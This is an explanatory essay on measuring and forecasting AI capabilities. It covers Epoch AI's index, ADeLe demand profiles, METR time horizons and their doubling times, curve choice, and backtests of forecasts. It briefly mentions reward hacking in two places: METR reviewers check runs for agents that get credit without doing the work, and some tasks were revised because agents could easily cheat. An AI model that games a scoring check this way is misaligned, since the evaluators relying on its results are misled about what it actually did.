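A single capability score doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. In the first fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. An analysis by Greg Burnham, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that two components explained most of the variation in much the same data. One was general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

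Models can rank differently on a general index than on one built from a single kind of benchmark. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. The software engineering scores are the better guide for forecasting automated programming.

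Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) in 2025. They chose 18 dimensions, mostly cognitive ones such as attention, logical reasoning and spatial reasoning, along with several fields of knowledge. For each dimension, they described each level of demand. On the academic knowledge dimensions, level 1 corresponds to primary school and level 5 to graduate study. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every dimension, and human raters checked a sample.

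A model's results on these questions give it an ability level on each dimension. To measure logical reasoning, for example, the method takes the questions that demand at least as much logical reasoning as any other ability, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as the level demanded rises. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Because the levels come from written descriptions, a model's profile stays the same when new models are added. On Epoch AI's index, each refit can change a model's score even if that model has no new results.

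A profile can predict results on a task that no model has attempted, which is its main attraction for forecasting. Epoch AI's formula needs the new test's difficulty and slope, which can't be estimated until some models have taken it. With ADeLe, forecasters can rate the questions' demands before any model takes the test and compare them with a model's abilities. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that predictors using these ratings beat those using the question text directly, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

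That result favours rated demands over raw text, but it doesn't compare a profile with a single capability score. A single score already predicts most benchmarks well, so a profile can improve on it mainly when the task's demands and the model's abilities are both uneven, as with image questions and a model trained mostly for code. ADeLe's procedure loses some of this advantage because it measures the dimensions nearly separately. If a question demands level 4 in logic and level 3 in chemistry, and a model that is excellent at logic fails it because it lacks the chemistry, the procedure counts the failure against the model's logic.

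A profile also requires more data to estimate. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) split the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests, to place people and models on the same scales. Human experts still led on fluid intelligence, and on a linear trend models would pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028. But four of the ten fitting runs converged on a different solution, which shifted such dates by a few months to years.

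A profile probably predicts performance on a particular new task better than a single number does, provided its dimensions cover what the task requires. ADeLe's current questions are all text and don't involve using tools or operating a computer. None is rated above level 5, which the best models already exceed. ADeLe would therefore be a poor guide to performance on OSWorld 2.0. For measuring the overall pace of progress at the frontier, the single number loses little information and is based on far more data.

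### A scale without a natural unit

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored 24 points above GPT-5, which scored 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Does the wider gap mean that the later advance was larger?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a gain of 10 points is equally "impressive" anywhere on it. The benchmark scores alone don't establish this. They are good evidence of which model is better, but how far apart models are on the scale depends on the logistic formula. Under that formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on a given test represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Nobody has shown independently that those gains are equal, or that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. If each benchmark could have its own shape, a stretched version of the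 scale would fit the scores just as well.

Stretching a scale changes what a straight-line forecast predicts. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 1, 2 and 3 on one scale. A second scale raises 2 to the power of each score, so the same models get 2, 4 and 8. Repeating the latest yearly gain predicts a score of 4 on the first scale for the next year. On the second scale it predicts 12, which corresponds to only about 3.6 on the first.

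The choice of tests can also bend the trend line. If researchers add many hard coding tests, models that are strong at coding will rise above the earlier trend, partly because "general capability" now includes more coding. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the fit. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at whatever separates the current best models, so the tests change as the models improve.

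Some of the index's apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from new tests. Reasoning models arrived that year, but so did many new tests in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models are strongest. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about one and a half times as steep as those of older ones.

METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time, but this gives Ho and colleagues only limited support. METR's measurements also join a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, which could produce a similar bend. On narrower sets of tests, the acceleration appears in a mathematics-only index but not in WeirdML, a single test. A more direct check would be to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model and see whether the bend remains.

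The best reply to the objection is that a forecast doesn't need a natural unit. A forecaster can project the index and then use the same fitted curves to convert the result into expected scores on named tests, which anyone can later check. That check works whether or not a point of capability is the same size at 130 as at 170. The forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to draw the straight line, but they can backtest that choice, because if past progress was regular on that scale, extrapolating from earlier scores should have predicted later ones well.

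This reply supports forecasts of test scores, but it does less to support claims about capability itself, such as that AI progress has doubled in speed. The long rise since GPT-4 would still appear under most reasonable choices of curve, because so many overlapping tests support it. Estimates of how much progress has sped up or slowed down are much less reliable. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

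## Measuring capability by the length of task an AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in a familiar unit, the time a person would need to do the same work. A score of 150 on Epoch AI's index, by contrast, means little to anyone who doesn't already know the index. METR states each horizon for a chosen probability of success, usually 50%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

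Measuring in time also puts very weak and very strong models on one chart. GPT-2, released in 2019, would have scored zero on a benchmark hard enough to challenge OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3.

### From tasks to a headline number

Kwa and colleagues, who worked at METR, started with 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's work, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks lasting from 1 minute to 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research engineering problems in machine learning. In a three-second task, the AI picks which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it writes a program that converts data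 from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it tries to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions. A program scores every task.

METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average, and timed them as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without human timings, METR used researchers' estimates.

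Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and failed attempts don't enter the average. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this makes the recorded lengths too short, presumably because many of the people who failed would have needed longer. But the testers came to each task without any background, which made them slow. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted, not the staff's. A two-hour task in METR's sense is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

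Next, METR puts the AI model in a scaffold it has already tried out on a separate set of tasks. The agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study and six now). Reviewers check for reward hacking, which means getting credit from the scoring program without doing the work. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the agent has to reach a human standard, which on RE-Bench is the average score people achieved in seven to nine hours.

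Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success whatever the value of *b*. This is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's formula, plotted against the logarithm of human time. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the AIs' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take people. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 20 variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

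Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

### GPT-5 on an eight-hour task

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first measurement of GPT-5 as 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the whole curve. The 80% figure means that (25/137)^b equals 0.25, so *b* is about 0.81. For an eight-hour task, (480/137)^0.81 is about 2.76, so the predicted chance of success is 1/3.76, or roughly 27%.

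The predicted success rate changes slowly with task length. GPT-5 should finish about one in four tasks more than three times as long as its horizon, but it should also fail one in five tasks that take a person only 25 minutes. The formula predicts a 99% success rate only for tasks of about half a minute.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considered a simpler rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. This would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps and any uncorrected mistake ruined it. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

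P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Eight hours is 3.5 of GPT-5's half-lives, so this rule gives it a chance of about 9%, a third of the logistic figure.

The rule has only one adjustable number, so it always puts a model's 80% horizon at about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. For GPT-5 it predicts 44 minutes, and METR estimated 25. The logistic curve can match both of GPT-5's figures, but a curve with two adjustable numbers is almost certain to.

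Success rates may fall more slowly with task length than Ord's rule predicts, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its overall success rate will fall to 50% on tasks about 2.4 hours long. On eight-hour tasks, it will fail nearly all of the harder ones but pass half of the easier ones, for an overall rate of 25%. A single half-life of 2.4 hours would predict 10%.

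METR's data are uneven in this way. METR found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern in results from 26 AIs. When an AI attempted a task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If each run had independently succeeded with the probability predicted by a METR-style curve, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent that has failed a task once will therefore often fail it again.

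*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two types of curve on mathematical programming problems. Both types gave much the same ranking of models and similar horizons. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary rather than an account of how an AI's reasoning breaks down. The choice of curve matters more at success rates far from 50%. Ord's rule puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at two minutes, four times the logistic figure. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

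### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like fixing a complex program in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

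An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean an AI can replace an employee for a day. An experienced employee knows the project, deals with other people, and often works towards goals that a program couldn't score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but their success on both rose about as fast over time.

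The gap between test tasks and ordinary work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. It estimates that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When the same models are compared, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

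Naam converted the METR-style figures from Epoch AI's index rather than measuring them, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even a ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's 2026 estimate, an AI would be able to finish ordinary work of a given length almost two years after it could finish test tasks of that length. Naam thinks the delay would be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

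### Which skills lengthened the horizon

METR wrote in 2025 that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to improvements in adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

They based this on reading transcripts of failed runs, 31 by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, and o1 only twice. The other counts did not fall. Errors of reasoning or mental arithmetic caused 6 of GPT-4's failures and 7 of o1's, and giving up too early caused 8 of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's. Because o1 succeeded on more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so these counts don't show that it reasoned worse or gave up more readily, but they don't show an improvement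 either. There is good evidence that agents got better at recovering from mistakes. The evidence that they got better at reasoning and tool use depends on the researchers' impressions of a small sample.

A forecaster in 2023 could easily have left abilities such as recovering from mistakes off a list of observed skills. A time horizon reflects these abilities even if nobody has listed them, because an agent that lacks one will fail the long tasks that require it. Using time horizons to forecast software work therefore makes errors from an incomplete list less likely. The forecast can still miss abilities that none of METR's tasks require, such as persuading a colleague to change a plan.

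### How the measurements changed

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the time horizon, with 228 tasks. It had added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring programs had errors, or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had provided usable timings for only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

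The new tasks changed METR's horizon estimates for the same models. The estimates are below, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets. METR now gives its first estimate for GPT-5 as 138 minutes, one minute more than it originally announced.

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
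| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

With a horizon of 214 minutes and the same slope as before, GPT-5's predicted chance on an eight-hour task rises from 27% to 34%.

The revision also made progress look faster, because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. In the 21 months between the GPT-4 version in the table and GPT-5, the horizon doubled four times on the original tasks and nearly six times on the new ones. For all models released since 2023, the revision reduced the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

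Most of the apparent drop in doubling time from seven months to 131 days arises because the first figure covers progress since 2019 and the second covers only progress since 2023. When METR combined the new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as on the original tasks.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, which made a smaller difference. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. A time horizon therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model, and a better scaffold might lengthen it.

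By early 2026 the tasks were too short to measure the best models well. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to nearly 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

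The interval is so wide because results near the top of a test give only a rough estimate of ability, as they do on Epoch AI's index. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

In November METR published an update with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also tested open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. The lengths of the new long tasks are again estimates (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on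 Verifiable Tasks*). METR can again observe the best models failing, but it has less evidence that a "week-long" task would take a person a week.

### How well human time tracks difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, without assuming that the relation between difficulty and human time was a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for AIs than two-minute ones.

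An AI whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. A rise from 4 minutes to 15 barely changes an AI's chance of success on tasks of any length.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by repeatedly fitting them to four fifths of the task families and scoring them on the rest. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

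The flat stretch also makes some 80% horizons hard to estimate precisely, including GPT-5's. If success hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a slightly lower success rate could move the 80% point from 25 minutes to, say, 12. Using 12 minutes in the formula instead of 25 raises GPT-5's estimated chance on the eight-hour task from 27% to 33%.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR calculates each horizon without using release dates, so the method doesn't build in the trend. They also found that METR's horizons almost exactly match a rescaled version of their own measure of general ability, which doesn't depend on human time. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of growing ability than of the length of task that AIs can finish. The steady rise through the minutes-long horizons of 2023 and 2024 comes partly from the straight-line assumption, since true horizons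 would have risen quickly through the flat stretch.

Nobody knows how difficulty for AIs grows with task length when tasks take days or weeks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation stays straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. If AIs find month-long tasks barely harder than week-long ones, a small advance could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty starts to rise more steeply with length, the horizon could stall while AIs keep improving.

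### Errors in the human timings

Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 as having no valid human timing. Even where METR has timings, it usually has only a few per task, and people differ in how long they take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the timings were off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

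The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. Suppose two models released a year apart have horizons of 30 minutes and 2 hours, which is two doublings. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, the horizons become 1 hour and 4 hours, which is still two doublings. A forecast of when AI will reach a given horizon is more sensitive to such an error. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 2.3-fold error moves the date by about five months, and a tenfold error by a little over 14 months.

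Errors that grow or shrink with task length don't cancel. If only the long tasks take people twice as long as METR recorded, the two horizons become 30 minutes and 4 hours. That is three doublings in a year, so the doubling time is four months instead of six. ErnestScribbler suspects this kind of error because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it without more data from METR.

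A check by Kwa and colleagues suggests that such errors can be large. They calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified from people's estimates of how long each problem would take, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They think the estimates may have been too short, especially for the easier problems, because the estimates were for people who already knew the code. This would have lowered the older models' horizons the most and made growth look too fast.

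### Estimating task length from AI results

Timing people is slow and expensive, and *BRIDGE* (2026) presents a way to avoid most of it. The method estimates each task's difficulty from which AIs solved it, then uses METR's timed tasks to fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line accounts for 81% of the variation, and it gives an estimated length for any other task that the same AIs have attempted. For example, if tasks at one level of difficulty take people 15 minutes and tasks two levels higher take 4 hours, a task at the level in between should take an hour.

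The paper applies this to benchmarks without exact timings, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. For comparison with humans, SWE-bench Verified has rough time ranges that people assigned to its problems, and Cybench has the time the first people to solve each challenge took.

BRIDGE could help a forecaster put many benchmarks on METR's scale, but its estimates rest on the assumption that human time predicts AI success, so they can't be independent evidence for it. If a task is quick for people and hard for AI, such as closing an unexpected pop-up, the method will overestimate how long it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is also a problem, because if two-minute and half-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, a forecaster can't use AI results to tell them apart.

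The method is least reliable for the longest tasks, where forecasters most need it, because hardly any tasks of that length have been timed. More human timings would fix this, but they are expensive. METR typically uses about four attempts per task, so timing a week-long task takes around 160 hours of work. Timing sixteen such tasks would take about as many hours as all the human attempts in the original study.

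## Projecting a trend forward

To extrapolate from past scores, a forecaster must choose the shape of the curve, the date at which the record starts, the quantity on the horizontal axis (usually time or computing power), and the width of the uncertainty band. Two people can make these choices sensibly from the same data and still produce forecasts that are years apart.

### Four curves

A linear trend adds the same amount every year, and an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor every year. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the curve doubles infinitely many times and reaches infinity after 1,200 days. A logistic curve starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling.

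METR's early data show how much the choice of curve matters. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes in November 2023. A straight line through those two points predicts 11 minutes for April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. An exponential predicts about 45 minutes. The simplest hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the last, becomes infinite about a week after the GPT-4 measurement. METR measured 110 minutes for o3, so the exponential's prediction was too low by a factor of more than two, but it was much closer than the others.

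Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because the horizons since 2019 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the slope hardly changes if they use 80% horizons instead of 50% horizons. They didn't expect the exponential trend to hold forever. An AI that could do every task human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. If anyone builds one, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential.

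A logistic curve suits a benchmark score because the ceiling is known to be 100%. A time horizon has no known ceiling, and forecasters can't infer one from the early part of the curve. Suppose a horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months. After 20 months it reaches 32 hours if there is no ceiling, 31.9 hours if the ceiling is 10,000 hours, and 31.0 hours if the ceiling is 1,000 hours. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so such measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the three cases. After 40 months the three horizons are 1,024, 929 and 506 hours.

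A logistic curve falls to half of the exponential that matches its early growth only when it reaches half of its ceiling, and by then it has only one doubling left. A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore has to argue from causes, such as a shortage of chips or money, because the curve itself will show very little sign of it in advance.

### One starting point, three doubling times

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes on version 1.1 of METR's tasks. METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double depends on how far back the trend starts, and the choice of starting date changes the projection for a year later almost fivefold.

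| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Projection for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

Fitting a trend to a long record of models reduces the effect of unusually strong or weak ones, but it gives weight to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which developers trained very differently from current models. A trend fitted to a short record reflects current methods, but a few unusual models can skew it.

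Faisal reported a working week, or roughly 40 hours, for the best models of November 2026, which is closest to the projection from the 131-day rate. The match is weaker evidence for that rate than it looks, though, because the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Projecting from the top of that interval at the slowest rate gives 44 hours, and projecting from the bottom at the fastest rate gives 49, so a result of about 40 hours hardly excludes either rate.

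The result also depends on the date of the comparison. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that could finish week-long tasks, came out only about ten months after Opus 4.5. Over ten months the three rates give 15, 26 and 55 hours, so by this count progress was faster than the middle rate. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is also between those of the middle and fastest rates.

### Six routes to a forecast

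Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on past data before using one to forecast future capabilities. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. Two methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from that input. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score.

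They tried two general measures. One was the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, a simplified version of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's method. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer. As in chess, a model's rating depends on which opponents it beats.

For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each route to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. They did this for six benchmarks, including IFEval and a set of hard mathematics problems, and counted only the errors on frontier models. The typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points, were:

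| General measure | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods both start from the release date, which is probably a proxy for better algorithms as well as larger training runs, whereas a measure of computation leaves out the algorithms. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

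For the real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. This method came second in the backtest, but they chose it because almost every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores that the best method needs. They could no longer use training computation because most leading developers had stopped disclosing it.

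They then ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in one simple scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved about 33% of the problems, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold. Because the gap was so large, they made separate forecasts for January 2026, predicting 54% for models in a simple scaffold and 87% for models in the best scaffolds available.

They also forecast that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. To get the interval, they resampled their data 10,000 times, refitted the curves each time and recorded how much the date moved. On RE-Bench, where they had scores for only eight models, the interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Resampling measures how much the date depends on which models are in the data, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or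 that developers change how they train models.

The forecast for the best scaffolds was slightly high. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models on the benchmark at the start of 2026, scored 80.9% in Anthropic's own test, about six points below the forecast and within the backtest's typical error. The frontier had passed 90% by June, when Claude Mythos 5 was at 95.5%, so the predicted date of March was at most three months too early.

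The forecast for simple scaffolds was far too low. In the minimal scaffold that the SWE-bench team uses for one of its leaderboards, Opus 4.5 resolved about 74% of the problems, 20 points more than predicted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 29 points lower with a plain scaffold than with a more elaborate one, but Opus 4.5 scored only about 7 points lower. This is probably because developers had begun training models to work as agents, so the models needed less help from the software around them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the new kind of training used for reasoning models might make their forecasts too cautious, since nearly all their data came from before those models.

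### Computing power as the input

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) put computation back on the horizontal axis. They wanted to know what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. These stages vary so much that models with the same pretraining can score very differently.

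Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a boundary instead of an average. For each amount of computation, the boundary is the score that 98% of models do not exceed. They used about 7,000 models, fitted an S-shaped boundary to those from one period, and checked it against those from the next. If the boundary still holds, about 98% of the newer models should fall on or below it.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two points of 98%. These four mainly test knowledge and general reasoning. On hard mathematics, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than predicted, and the same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval. A newer model could do better at mathematics than one from a few months earlier with the same pretraining.

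Post-training probably explains the difference. On knowledge tests, models that have had only pretraining already score close to the boundary, so post-training has little to add. They score well below it on mathematics and instruction following, where a program can check the answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. Contamination could also have raised the mathematics scores, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of it in frontier models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

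On the four stable benchmarks, each test period lasted about three months, and Zhang and colleagues compared models only within the range of computation that both periods covered. They showed that the relation between computation and scores remained stable from one period to the next, but not that it extends to larger models than anyone had yet trained. Using computation reduced the average error in the 98% figure only modestly, from 3.6 points to 2.2.

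### What keeps a trend going

A trend over time continues only while its causes do. One cause of the trend in AI capabilities is growth in the computation used for training. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs double in size about every nine months, and developers need ever more money to keep that up.

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to help. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so the total's growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's did. This source of acceleration will run out once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

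Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is another cause, and it may have temporarily sped up the trend. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable fraction of computing spending.

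For example, suppose a developer triples its training computation every year, and one year also raises the share for reinforcement learning from 2% to 20%. Computation for reinforcement learning grows 30-fold that year. The share can then rise at most fivefold more, to 100%, after which computation for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. As of November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared in METR's horizons, which were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

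The third cause is better algorithms. If AI systems speed up the research that improves AI systems, each advance brings the next one sooner, and the trend could steepen from exponential growth to something closer to hyperbolic growth.

### How much AI speeds up researchers

Most of the evidence on this comes from researchers' own estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Their median estimate of how much faster they worked was higher, at three times. METR expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value, because people use some of the time they save for less valuable work. It also gives reasons to doubt the size of all these estimates.

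Kwa (2026) instead started from a count of merged code. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research must have sped up by less than that. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and tried several standard economic models, each of which implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about code quality is the weak point, because AI systems can easily produce more lines than a job needs.

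In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a fourfold speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely. Under its demanding definition, the AI had to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a randomised pilot that didn't rely on self-reports. Participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much either helped relative to working without AI. The task also suits AI well, because a script's speed is easy to measure.

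### METR's assessment of Anthropic

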